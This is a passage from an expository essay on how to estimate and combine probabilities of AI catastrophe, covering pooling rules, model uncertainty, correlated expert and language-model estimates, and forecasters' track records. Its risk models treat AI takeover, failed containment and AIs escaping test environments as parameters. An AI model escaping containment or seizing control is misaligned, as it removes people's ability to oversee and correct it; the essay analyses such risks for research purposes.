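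Both the 18.7% and the 1.6% rely on the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extreme values far more influence than an ordinary mean does. For the 18.7%, Bates averaged the answers to each question and then multiplied the averages. For the 1.6%, the multiplying came first and the averaging last. With this kind of average, the order matters. Changing one answer from 90% to 99.9% multiplies its odds by 111, which can noticeably raise the average for that question, but it raises any product containing that answer by only 11%. Very low answers pull down both. With ordinary means and independent draws, the order makes no difference. The ordinary mean of the 5,000 products was 9.65%, and multiplying the ordinary means for each question gives 9.74%. (Bates put the small difference down to missing answers.)

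The ordinary mean is the right average for one person who is unsure which world she lives in. If a fair coin decides whether the risk is 1% or 33%, her probability of catastrophe is 17%. The geometric mean of the odds would give about 7%. Other averages may be defensible for combining the views of different people. Bates considered the choice of average less important than the spread, because a world with a 1% risk and one with a 50% risk require different precautions.

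A more serious objection is that the method mixes answers from people who see the whole problem differently. Suppose the two worlds in the earlier example are two people, one who gives 95% for every step and one who gives 45%. Their overall probabilities are 74% and 1%, with a mean of 37%. Drawing each step from either person at random gives a mean of only 12%, because 62 of the 64 combinations are mixtures that neither person believes. If the first person is right about one step, she may well be right about the others too, and the method doesn't account for this.

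Bates called this the strongest argument against using the method for AI risk, and compared the results with what each respondent's own answers implied. Keeping each person's six answers together gave an ordinary mean of about 17.3% instead of 9.65%, and a geometric mean of the odds of 2.3% instead of 1.6%. The comparison is rough because some respondents had skipped questions, but mixing different people's answers seems to have nearly halved the ordinary mean.

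Disagreement between people is also a poor measure of how uncertain each of them is. If all 42 had answered 50% to every question, the simulation would have shown no uncertainty, even if they chose 50% because they had no idea. A wide spread could also come from people who are each very confident in a different answer. The method treats the answers as estimates of one unknown quantity, but the differences between them might only reflect a difference in outlook between optimists and pessimists.

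The low figure also depended on a few extreme answers. After a reader asked about outliers, Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of answers to each question, and the geometric mean of the odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%. The 1.6% was therefore not a stable summary of what most respondents thought, though the extreme answers may not have been mistaken.

The survey provides weak evidence that the multiple-stage fallacy did not strongly bias respondents' estimates. Their direct estimates of catastrophe were roughly equal to the product of their answers to the separate steps. If long chains of steps strongly biased people's judgment, the product should have been much lower. The evidence is weak because people who have just answered questions about the separate steps may adjust their overall answer to match.

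Before running the survey, Bates searched two forums for models of AI catastrophe with a probability on every step, and found eleven. They were Carlsmith's model and ten reviews of it, so they all used the same tree with different numbers. Sampling from them can show how uncertain people are about the numbers, but not what would happen if the tree were wrong.

### When the model itself may be wrong

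Ord and Sandberg had earlier worked with Rafaela Hillerbrand on exactly this problem. Their formula has the same form as the one for cruxes. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument behind an estimate is sound, then

P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a model gives a risk of 0.1%, an analyst is 90% sure that the model is sound, and she would put the risk at 20% if it isn't. Her overall probability is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%. That is about 21 times the model's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. Refining the model until it gives 0.01% would only lower the total to about 2.0%, while checking the model until she was 99% sure it was sound would lower the total to about 0.3%.

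Very low estimates are therefore hard to sustain. If Thorstad allowed a 1% chance that his reasoning was unsound, and a 5% risk in that case, his overall probability would be at least 0.05%, which is 2,500 times his stated estimate of one in five million. That is still low, and he might reply that he had already allowed for such mistakes. But anyone who gives an estimate as low as his has to be almost perfectly confident in both the model and the reasoning behind its numbers.

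Doubt about the model can also lower an estimate. Someone who gives the 25% from the 2017 paper half weight, and would otherwise say 5%, arrives at 15%.

The formula doesn't give the probability to use if the model is wrong, so the original disagreement returns when experts choose that number. A sceptic may accept the model's estimate of 0.1% and the 90% chance that the model is right, but put the risk at 0.2% if it is wrong, which gives a total of 0.11%. He and the analyst who says 20% disagree about the risk in general, so a better model would help only if they both trusted it.

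### Several models instead of one

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) find no consensus on which kind of diagram, such as a fault tree or Bayesian network, best suits a given AI risk. They report on a workshop of 22 experts that mainly considered AI-assisted attacks, with some attention to loss of control. When two groups model the same scenario with different kinds of diagram, their results are difficult to compare.

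Most existing models treat their parameters as independent, which Jackson and colleagues think is rarely justified. An AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection. The number of possible relationships grows quickly with the size of the model, because five parameters form ten pairs that might be related, and ten form 45. Estimating all those relationships may introduce so much new uncertainty that the larger model is no improvement.

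A Bayesian network can represent such relationships in a diagram, with arrows from each variable to those it affects and a table giving the probability of each variable for every combination of its causes. For example, a race between developers could make them more likely both to fail to give an AI safe goals and to fail to contain it. If the network includes the race as a common cause of both failures, new evidence that a race is under way raises the probability of both. In the earlier example, the common cause is the kind of world the expert lives in.

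The tables can become very large. A yes-or-no event with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. Experts would have to supply most of these numbers with little data to guide them. Standard Bayesian networks also can't contain loops. If a serious accident leads governments to regulate AI, and regulation then changes the chance of another accident, the modeller has to add separate variables for each period, which makes the network even larger. Participants at the workshop doubted that so much detail is worthwhile when data are scarce, since it can make a guess look precise.

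They largely agreed that the field should expect to use several models. A model for deciding whether a risk has crossed a legal limit may be a poor one for choosing between safety measures. Researchers can also check models with different structures against one another. If the models give similar answers, that is a reason for more confidence, and if they don't, the differences show which assumptions matter most. Agreement counts for less when the models are derived from the same earlier model, as the eleven that Bates found were. Models can also share omissions. Jackson and colleagues point out that most cover only some of the ways things could go wrong, so their totals may be closer to a minimum than to a best estimate.

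Weather forecasters combine models by giving more weight to those that have predicted well, a method called Bayesian model averaging. Jackson and colleagues suggest it as an example for AI risk, but they note that the catastrophes haven't happened, so there are no outcomes to score the models against. For now, any weights would have to come from judgments about which model is more plausible, and experts already disagree about that.

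Jackson and colleagues suggest that models may still be useful if they rank safety measures in the same order, even if their overall estimates differ widely. In all three scenarios fitted to Bengio, Amodei and Musk, halving the chance of an AI takeover reduces p(doom) more than halving the chance of misalignment does. But in Musk's scenario, halving the chance of a takeover would also cut the chance of a takeover that goes well from 65% to 32%, so people who agree on the ranking may still disagree about whether to act on it.

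## How should differing probabilities be combined?

Getting a single probability from experts who disagree requires a rule for combining their estimates. Statisticians call this opinion pooling. Dietrich and List (2014) argue in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that no rule suits every case, because the choice depends on what the result is for. A rule that represents every member of a committee fairly may be a poor way to get at the truth. The choice also depends on whether the experts have all seen the same information or each know something the others don't.

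### Mean, median and geometric mean of odds

The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities:

pooled p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ is the first expert's probability and w₁ is her weight, and the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, the linear pool is the ordinary mean. It suits someone who thinks one of the experts has the right probability but doesn't know which, and who weights each expert by the chance that he or she is the one.

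The logarithmic pool multiplies instead of adding. For a yes-or-no event, it is the weighted geometric mean of the experts' odds:

pooled odds = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ

With two experts and equal weights, the geometric mean of odds is the square root of the product of their odds. It suits experts who have the same evidence but read its strength differently, because evidence multiplies odds. The median depends only on the order of the estimates, so using it assumes that how far the highest and lowest estimates are from the middle carries no useful information.

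The rules differ most when the estimates are extreme. If one expert says 99% and another says 0.01%, the mean of their probabilities is about 50%, and so is the median, since there are only two experts. The geometric mean of their odds (99 and about 0.0001) is about 0.0995, which is a probability of about 9%. This is well below 50% because 0.01% (9,999 to 1 against) is much further from even odds than 99% (99 to 1 in favour).

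Of the reviewers of Carlsmith's report, Kokotajlo put the risk at 65% and Thorstad at one in five million. The mean of their estimates (the linear pool) is 32.5%, while the geometric mean of their odds (the logarithmic pool) gives 0.06%. If Thorstad had said 0.2%, ten thousand times more, the linear pool would have risen by only a tenth of a percentage point, but the logarithmic pool would have risen to nearly 6%. The linear pool is therefore almost unaffected by differences between very low estimates. This is a serious drawback if the low estimate comes from someone with good inside information, but an advantage if it comes from someone careless with small numbers.

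The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers a person who has heard 10% from one expert and 1% from another and has no idea which to trust. If she gives each an even chance of being right, she should use the ordinary mean, 5.5%, just as she would if a coin flip decided whether the risk was 10% or 1%. She would need a further reason, such as thinking that both experts are partly right, to go as low as the 3.2% given by the geometric mean of the odds.

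If anyone with nonzero weight answers 0%, the logarithmic pool is 0%, whatever the others answer. An answer of 100% likewise makes it 100%, and the pool is undefined if one person answers 0% and another answers 100%. Dietrich and List therefore define it only for experts who rule nothing out completely. At least one in twenty researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey answered 0%, so the survey's logarithmic pool is 0%. An analyst can replace the zeros with a small number, but the result then depends on that number. If 95 people out of 100 answer 10% and the other five answer 0%, replacing the zeros with 0.1% gives a pool of about 8%, and replacing them with one in a million gives about 6%.

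On ordinary questions, the geometric mean of odds has a slightly better track record than the median or the mean. On 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, it had a Brier score of 0.116, against 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the mean. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. The differences are small, which fits the conclusion in *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989), a review of the earlier literature, that simple methods often do reasonably well compared with complex ones. The review also found that combining forecasts can improve accuracy substantially. But the Metaculus data include no case of human extinction, and a rule that works for elections may not work for an unprecedented event.

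The choice of rule also depends on how serious different errors are. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* matches each method of scoring forecasts with a pooling rule. The matching rule gives the best guaranteed result for someone who earns that score and pays the experts by it. The linear pool matches the Brier score, while the logarithmic pool matches a score whose penalty grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero.

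### Splitting the event, and learning something new

Suppose two experts both put AI catastrophe at 10%. The first divides this into 9% for extinction and 1% for permanent disempowerment, and the second into 1% and 9%. Pooling their answers about catastrophe as a whole gives 10% under either rule. Applying the linear pool separately to extinction, disempowerment and neither gives 5% for extinction and 5% for disempowerment, which still add up to 10%.

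The logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome, then scales the results so that they add up to 100%. For example, two people might both put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, with one giving 9% to extinction and 1% to disempowerment, and the other giving the reverse. The geometric mean of 9% and 1% is 3%, so extinction and disempowerment get 3% each and "neither" gets 90%. Scaling these up from 96% gives a total chance of catastrophe of 6.25%. This is lower than the 10% they agree on only because catastrophe was split into two outcomes. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) gives a similar example about heavy and light rain.

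With the linear pool, an organiser cannot change the pooled risk by adding or removing questions. That matters for surveys of catastrophe, where people disagree about which outcomes to list. The median doesn't have this advantage. If a third expert gives 1% to extinction and 1% to disempowerment, the median is 1% for each, but the median for catastrophe as a whole is still 10%.

An advantage of the logarithmic pool over averaging is that it gives the same result whether new evidence is applied before or after pooling, a property statisticians call external Bayesianity. In the 2017 model, Bostrom's arguments gave a 51.3% probability of catastrophe and Goertzel's gave 10%. Suppose both men accept that a new research result is four times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. If each updates first, their probabilities rise to 81% and 31%, with a mean of 56%. If an analyst averages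 their old estimates first, she gets 30.7%, which the same evidence raises to 64%. The logarithmic pool gives 58% in either order. Dietrich and List point out that without external Bayesianity, someone could influence the group's conclusion by choosing when to release evidence.

Elkin and Pettigrew don't think the linear pool's failure here is very damaging. They imagine two equally good judges of horses, Daniel and Fang. Daniel thinks it very likely that a horse called Sugar won yesterday's race, and Fang thinks it very unlikely. The newspaper then reports that she won. Daniel made the better prediction, so he now deserves more weight on whether Sugar will win today. A theorem by Howard Raiffa gives the exact adjustment, which multiplies each person's weight by the probability he gave to the evidence and then scales the weights to add up to 1.

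The same adjustment removes the discrepancy in the example of Bostrom and Goertzel. If the new result was 80% likely to appear when a catastrophe was coming and 20% likely otherwise, its overall probability was 51% on Bostrom's figures and 26% on Goertzel's. Bostrom's weight would therefore rise from 50% to 66%, and the weighted mean of their updated estimates would be 64%, the same as if their estimates had been pooled before updating. The linear pool is therefore consistent over time only if the analyst changes the weights as evidence comes in. For ASI, there are few agreed results on which to base such changes.

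### No rule has every good property

By the time of Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, the literature on pooling was large enough to need a taxonomy and an annotated bibliography. Much of the theory starts from the properties that a good rule should have and asks which rules have them. Four of these seem modest:

- If all the experts have identical probabilities for everything, the group keeps them.
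- The group's probability for an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event.
- Updating before pooling gives the same result as updating afterwards.
- No single expert always decides the answer.

Elkin and Pettigrew combine two theorems to show that no rule for producing a single set of probabilities has all four properties. János Aczél and Carl Wagner, and separately Kevin McConway, proved the first around 1980: only linear pools satisfy the requirements about unanimity and about single events. Albert Madansky proved the second in 1964. Unless the experts happen to agree on certain probabilities, a linear pool with fixed weights gives the same result whether the probabilities are updated before or after pooling only if one expert gets all the weight.

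The first theorem requires at least three possible outcomes. For a yes-or-no question, the geometric mean of the odds has all four properties, because neither outcome is subdivided. The conflict appears once someone divides catastrophe into kinds or causes, as every risk model does.

Yes-or-no verdicts from experts would be harder to combine than probabilities. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* finds that the same kinds of requirements that lead to averaging for probabilities lead to dictatorship for such verdicts. A panel that votes on whether alignment is hard, whether containment will fail and whether both are true can reach inconsistent answers unless it gives up one of the requirements or lets one member decide.

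Dietrich and List conclude that fairness can justify the linear pool but the search for truth cannot. Their conclusion seems too strong if someone treats the experts as rival hypotheses, because the linear pool then follows from the rules of probability. The conclusion better describes a committee that fixes its weights once and never changes them.

They also show that a linear pool can't generally give an expert more weight on the subjects she knows best. For example, if exactly one of three outcomes will happen, one expert might give them probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, and a second might give them 20%, 60% and 20%. An analyst who trusts only the first expert about the first outcome and only the second expert about the second would get 60%, 60% and 20%, which add up to 140%. Baum and colleagues gave Bostrom a different weight for each parameter and still got a usable probability, because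 they pooled the parameters first and then multiplied the results to get the total.

### Averaging first or multiplying first

Bostrom's and Goertzel's estimates can be averaged with equal weights in two ways. The linear pool averages their total probabilities, giving (0.513 + 0.10) / 2 ≈ 0.307. Baum and colleagues' method averages each parameter before multiplying and gives 0.259, nearly five percentage points lower, although the experts, weights and fault tree are the same.

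The gap comes from the correlation between one person's beliefs. For any two parameters x and y, and two experts B and G with equal weights,

average of the products − product of the averages = (x_B − x_G)(y_B − y_G) / 4

This is the covariance of the two parameters across the experts. It is positive if the expert with the higher x also has the higher y. Bostrom is more pessimistic on all three parameters, so the covariance is positive for every pair. For P4 and P5, which concern whether humans and then the AI itself fail to give it safe goals, the covariance is 0.5 × 0.45 / 4 = 0.056. Multiplying this by the average P3 of 0.55 gives a contribution of 0.031 to the gap. The other two pairs add 0.009 and 0.007 in the same way, for a total of 0.047. If Bostrom and Goertzel had swapped only their views on P5, pooling the totals would have given 0.23, less than 0.259.

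The analyst can recover the missing 0.047 by updating along the chain, as with Carlsmith's premises, and changing the weights at each step as Raiffa's theorem requires. Bostrom's weight rises from 50% to 54.5% if containment fails, because he gave that outcome a higher probability, and to 73% if humans also fail to give the AI safe goals. The averages for P4 and P5 then become 0.673 and 0.828, and 0.55 × 0.673 × 0.828 gives 0.307.

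Multiplying the plain averages assumes that an expert who is right about one parameter is no more or less likely to be right about the next. This is reasonable if the questions require different kinds of knowledge, as do the questions of how soon people can spot deception and what a superintelligence would do with its own goals. Pooling the totals is right if the two experts hold rival views of AI and one view is correct as a whole.

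Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized*, defend pooling the probabilities of basic events first and deriving the rest from them. People usually judge a compound event by thinking about its parts, so a group that pools the parts first reasons in the same order. Deriving the compound probabilities also requires an estimate of how the parts are correlated, which could come from the experts themselves, so Dietrich and List don't recommend simply multiplying the pooled probabilities.

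Pooling Bostrom's and Goertzel's totals introduces a correlation that neither man's numbers in the model contain. Each total is a plain product of three fixed numbers, yet in the linear pool unsafe goals are more likely if containment fails. Elkin and Pettigrew show that this is a general result. When two people both consider two events independent, the linear pool nearly always makes the events dependent, unless the people agree about the probability of one event or one person has all the weight. Dietrich and List argue, however, that a group only has reason to preserve judgments of independence that reflect how events cause one another. Here the new correlation comes from uncertainty about which expert to believe, not from any effect of containment on an AI's goals.

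The clusters in the experts' beliefs don't settle which order is right, because opinions on the parameters can go together even if the facts don't. Two thirds of the gap comes from P4 and P5, which goal-content integrity may push in opposite directions. The order makes little difference with the weights that Baum and colleagues chose. They favour Goertzel strongly on P3 and Bostrom strongly on P5, so even the closest possible link between the parameters would raise their total only from 25.4% to 26.1%.

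With the geometric mean of odds, the two orders rank the other way round.

| | Pool the two totals | Pool each parameter, then multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 0.307 | 0.259 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.255 | 0.318 |

As in Bates's survey, high answers such as Bostrom's 0.95 count for more when the analyst pools them before multiplying. Depending on the rule, an analyst could report anything from 25% to 32% from the same inputs. That range is narrow compared with the gap between the two men's estimates, so for this pair the result depends less on the rule than on which man the analyst believes.

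### Moving the answer away from 50%

These rules usually give an answer between the lowest and highest estimates, but the right answer sometimes lies outside that range. The philosopher David Christensen describes a doctor who is 97% confident that a drug dose is correct and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident in it. Averaging would slightly lower the doctor's confidence, although the colleague's opinion seems to be a reason to raise it.

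Dietrich and List explain when such a boost is justified. If several climate experts each reach 90% from a much lower starting point, and each relies on evidence that the others haven't seen, the group has more evidence than any one of them, so its probability should be above 90%. If they all reached 90% from the same evidence, the group's probability should stay at 90%.

Extremising is a simple correction of this kind. An analyst takes the geometric mean of the odds and raises it to a power a greater than 1:

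extremised odds = (pooled odds)^a

Raising odds to the power a = 2 turns a probability of 80% (odds of 4) into 94% (odds of 16), and 20% into about 6%. Using a power makes sense when experts have separate evidence. If n experts all started at 50% and then each received separate evidence, each expert's odds are the strength of her own evidence. The group should multiply all n odds together, which is the same as raising their geometric mean to the power n. If the experts all saw the same evidence, the power should be 1. Most real groups are somewhere between these two cases, so their power should be between 1 and n.

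In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues tested extremising on 69 geopolitical questions put to more than a thousand forecasters, and extremised forecasts did better than plain averages. On the Metaculus questions, extremising with a power of 2.5 improved the Brier score only from 0.116 to 0.115 and made the logarithmic score worse. Extremising improves forecasts when forecasters are too cautious as a group, but otherwise makes them worse.

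Extremising has another weakness when the event is AI catastrophe, because it treats 50% as the starting point. Suppose three experts with separate evidence all say 20%. If they started at 50%, each one's evidence lowered the estimate, and combining their evidence gives about 1.5%. If they started at 5%, each one's evidence multiplied the odds by 4.75, and combining it gives about 85%. The result therefore depends on what the experts believed before they saw any evidence, which is what people disagree about when they argue over whether survival or extinction is the default outcome.

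Extremising Bostrom and Goertzel's pooled 25.5% by raising its odds to the power 2.5 would give 6.4%, which is lower than either man's total. Their dispute doesn't justify that, because Goertzel was replying to Bostrom's book, so they were interpreting largely the same arguments, and neither had private evidence against catastrophe. The participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had also spent months sharing their reasons with one another. Extremising makes more sense for people who work at different companies and can't discuss unpublished results, but only if an analyst can tell what each of them started from.

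In principle, one could treat the experts' answers as evidence like any other instead of combining them by a fixed rule, an approach Dietrich and List call supra-Bayesian pooling. It requires an observer who can say how likely each combination of answers would be if catastrophe were coming and if it were not. In *Support for Geometric Pooling*, Baccelli and Stewart set out restrictive conditions under which this approach gives the same result as the logarithmic pool. For weather forecasters, the observer could estimate the required probabilities from past forecasts. No comparable record exists for ASI, so the observer would have to guess them, and the result would depend partly on the observer's own opinion.

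### What 241 answers are worth

Shared sources are a problem when combining human experts' estimates, and the problem is even clearer in Kauk's survey of language models. The survey's 241 models came from 33 developers and gave an average risk of 10.2%. If their answers were independent measurements, that average would be accurate to within about 0.6 percentage points. Kauk also asked every model five times at each level of reasoning it offered, collecting 3,220 valid answers. The repetition measures the models' answers more precisely but adds no information about the risk itself.

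Developers probably trained the models on the same published surveys, so treating their answers as independent gives absurd results. If each model had started at 50% and reached 10% through separate evidence, multiplying their odds would give a risk below one in 10²⁰⁰. If each had instead risen from 5% to 10%, combining the evidence in the same way would make catastrophe practically certain.

A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors use up the value of extra answers. If every pair of answers has errors with correlation r, then n answers are worth

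n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 241 models are worth about two independent answers, and a million models would still be worth about two. Even at 0.1 they are worth fewer than ten. Kauk's data can't reveal the true correlation, because nobody knows the correct probability and so nobody can measure the errors.

Closer agreement doesn't necessarily indicate better evidence either. The standard deviation of the estimates was 5.5 percentage points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 among later ones. The newer models' estimates may reflect a better understanding of AI, but Kauk notes that these models may also share more training data or similar alignment methods. Their estimates were no higher on average, but their ranges had higher upper ends, so the estimates were closer together even though the ranges indicated more uncertainty.

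More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from 7.0% for a typical model at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. This pattern is harder to explain as simple repetition. More capable models may take into account something the others miss, or they may have retained more of the writing about AI risk, which comes from people who are more worried than most. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates persist when developers withhold published estimates from the training data. That would remove the most obvious shared source but leave in the thousands of essays that argue the risk is high or low without giving a number.

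People who run surveys could do a simpler version of the same check by asking respondents which published estimates they remember, then comparing the answers of those who remember none with everyone else's. Researchers who have read that their colleagues say 5% or 10% may repeat that figure in the next survey.

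## Whose estimate should count for more?

Baum and colleagues based the weights in their average on their own opinion of Bostrom's and Goertzel's arguments. An analyst who wants a less personal basis could give more weight to people who know the subject, who have predicted well before, whose arguments survive criticism, or who have little to gain from being believed. These criteria favour different people, whose estimates differ widely.

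### Three kinds of expertise

| Qualification | What its holders know best | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | how developers train current systems, and what those systems can do | 10% (AI researchers, December 2024) |
| AI safety | how attempts to align or control an AI can fail | 25% (AI safety leaders, February 2026) |
| Forecasting | how often things change, and how confident to be | 0.38% (superforecasters, 2022) |

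The superforecasters' figure covers only extinction by 2100, while the other two include permanent disempowerment, so the real gap is probably smaller. Even so, counting only one of these qualifications largely determines an analyst's answer.

Being good at building AI, studying its safety or forecasting doesn't make someone good at the other two. An engineer who can halve the cost of training a model may never have thought about what it would do unsupervised. A safety researcher may know a dozen ways for control to fail but have no practice in judging how often such things happen. Superforecasters have that practice, but over periods much shorter than the more than 26,000 days left until 2100. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could tell which events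 would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

None of the three qualifications covers how people would die. In Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, an AFP report, the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggests that an out-of-control AI could spread new pathogens, or provoke a nuclear war by hacking into early-warning systems. A virologist knows better than he does whether a pathogen could kill everyone. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* objects that most AI insiders who fear extinction know very little about the fields relevant to how it would happen. That is a good objection to scenarios that involve a specific weapon, but it is weaker against Russell's other argument, that humans may be no better at guessing a superintelligence's methods than chimpanzees would be at guessing ours.

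In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) give another reason for a wider idea of expertise. They argue that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society differ mainly in their beliefs about history, such as how long exponential growth can last and how far ahead anyone can predict technology. Technical knowledge doesn't settle those questions, though knowing history doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. One of their examples is Henry Adams, a historian of technology who used the growth of coal extraction to predict in 1909 that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

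A fault tree lets an analyst weight experts differently on each part of the problem. She could give security specialists the most weight on containment and safety researchers the most on giving an AI good goals. It is harder to name an expert on whether a superintelligence would correct its own goals, because nobody has studied a superintelligence.

### Testing experts on questions with known answers

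Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed a method for judging experts by test results instead of reputation. Before the real questions, experts answer test questions from their field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each unknown quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. She should choose them so that the truth falls below the low value 5% of the time, below the middle value half the time, and below the high value 95% of the time.

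An expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. Suppose there are 20 questions, and the true answers fall into one expert's four intervals 1, 8, 10 and 1 times. These counts are close to ideal, so she scores about 0.97. If another expert's counts are 4, 5, 5 and 6, half of the answers lie outside his ranges, and he scores about 0.0001. Cooke multiplies calibration by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, so that experts can't do well just by giving very wide ones. The analyst drops anyone whose calibration falls below a cutoff and weights the rest by the product of their two scores. The overconfident expert would lose nearly all his influence, however eminent he was.

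Researchers have disagreed about whether good scores carry over to new questions. In 2008, Robert Clemen doubted that Cooke's weights reliably beat equal weights on questions the analyst hadn't used to set Cooke's weights. Abigail Colson and Cooke later tested this on a larger collection of studies and found that Cooke's weights usually did better.

Those studies used test questions similar to the real ones. Analysts can test volcanologists on past eruptions before asking about a restless volcano. They could test AI experts on next year's benchmark scores, but predicting a benchmark score is very different from predicting what a superintelligence will do. Questions about mishaps, such as how many AI agents will break out of their test environments next year, would be closer to the containment parameter, but they would still concern systems that people can switch off.

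Rare events are also a poor test of an expert's forecasts. Suppose one expert gives a type of disaster a 2% chance each time the danger arises, and another gives it 0.1%. If the danger then arises a hundred times without a disaster, the result favours the second expert by only about seven to one. There is no comparable series of cases for human extinction.

### How the forecasters have done

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the closest equivalent to Cooke's test in this field. In 2025 the organisers scored the first 38 of its 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and domain experts had nearly identical accuracy. The most accurate group was only 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate one, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Superforecasters and domain experts both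 did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. These results don't justify giving either group's estimates more weight than the other's.

The results look different for the AI questions alone. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened on three benchmarks (competition mathematics, multiple-choice exams and questions about long texts) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

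| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters more than experts. By Bayes' theorem, an analyst who gave the groups equal weight at first should multiply each group's weight by the probability it gave to each result. If the four results were independent, the experts would then have about 65 times the superforecasters' weight. But unexpectedly fast progress explains all four, and counting them as a single result of average strength gives a ratio of less than 3 to 1.

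Neither ratio changes the combined risk estimate much. The experts' median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%, which average 1.7%. The smaller ratio raises the average to 2.3%, and the larger one raises it to just under 3%. No weighting of these two medians can exceed the experts' 3%, however badly the superforecasters did on AI progress.

The experts' tendency to expect change made them less accurate than the superforecasters on some other technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and again the experts were further off. If these experts underestimated AI less only because they expect more of technology in general, their better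 results on AI are weak evidence that they know more about it.

Individual forecasters of both kinds also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. A forecaster who always expects things to stay as they are will do well on such questions but will miss a rare, important change.

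LEAP, the institute's monthly panel, has been running since 2025, and in one early result its experts underestimated AI again. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, five years early. The miss is smaller when counted in problems solved. One reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, and that earlier models had already solved three between them.

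The panel's forecasts for long software tasks may fail the same way. In spring 2026, experts and superforecasters expected that by the end of the year AI would manage tasks of about three and a half hours with 80% success. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that while the survey was still open, METR measured three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was below both groups' forecasts, which could still prove right. One clear miss and one unresolved forecast aren't enough to establish how accurate LEAP is.

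Superforecasters have moved towards the experts. On a ten-point scale of technological importance, their mean forecast for AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06, so the gap between the two groups shrank by more than half.

Some people with high risk estimates have predicted AI progress well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which three quarters of respondents gave more than a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Respondents' median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the project's staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, apparently in the same survey. Kokotajlo, who came 41st, had put the risk of catastrophe at 65% when reviewing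 Carlsmith's report. The reported ranks cover only staff who agreed to be named, and people who did badly have less reason to agree. All three made their worst errors by overestimating progress on a benchmark.

### From benchmarks to catastrophe

One option is to give more weight to the more accurate forecasters' estimates of catastrophe. To see whether those estimates differed from the rest, the institute compared each tournament participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero. With at most 169 people and 38 questions, the test could easily have missed a weak link, but a strong one is unlikely.

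A forecast of catastrophe from advanced AI combines the chance that such AI arrives with the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it does. A good record of forecasting AI benchmarks is evidence that someone can estimate the first. In the institute's adversarial collaboration, the two sides already agreed on that chance, with median estimates of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned that such AI would arrive by 2100. If catastrophe requires such AI, their overall estimates of 0.12% and 20% imply a risk of about 0.13% and 23% once it exists. Even if the sceptics became certain that it would arrive, their overall estimate would rise only to about 0.13%.

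This calculation ignores timing, and timing gives the inference some force. The median sceptic didn't expect AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future until 2450. If a sceptic's forecast for the Mathematical Olympiad was years too late, this one could be centuries too late. The sceptics also gave a 7.6% chance of a wider set of bad outcomes from AI before 2100, and another 12% in the century after. If faster progress moved that later risk into this century, their figure for this century would be nearly 20%. The benchmarks therefore matter to sceptics who are relaxed because AI seems far off, though not to those who think it will be harmless whenever it comes.

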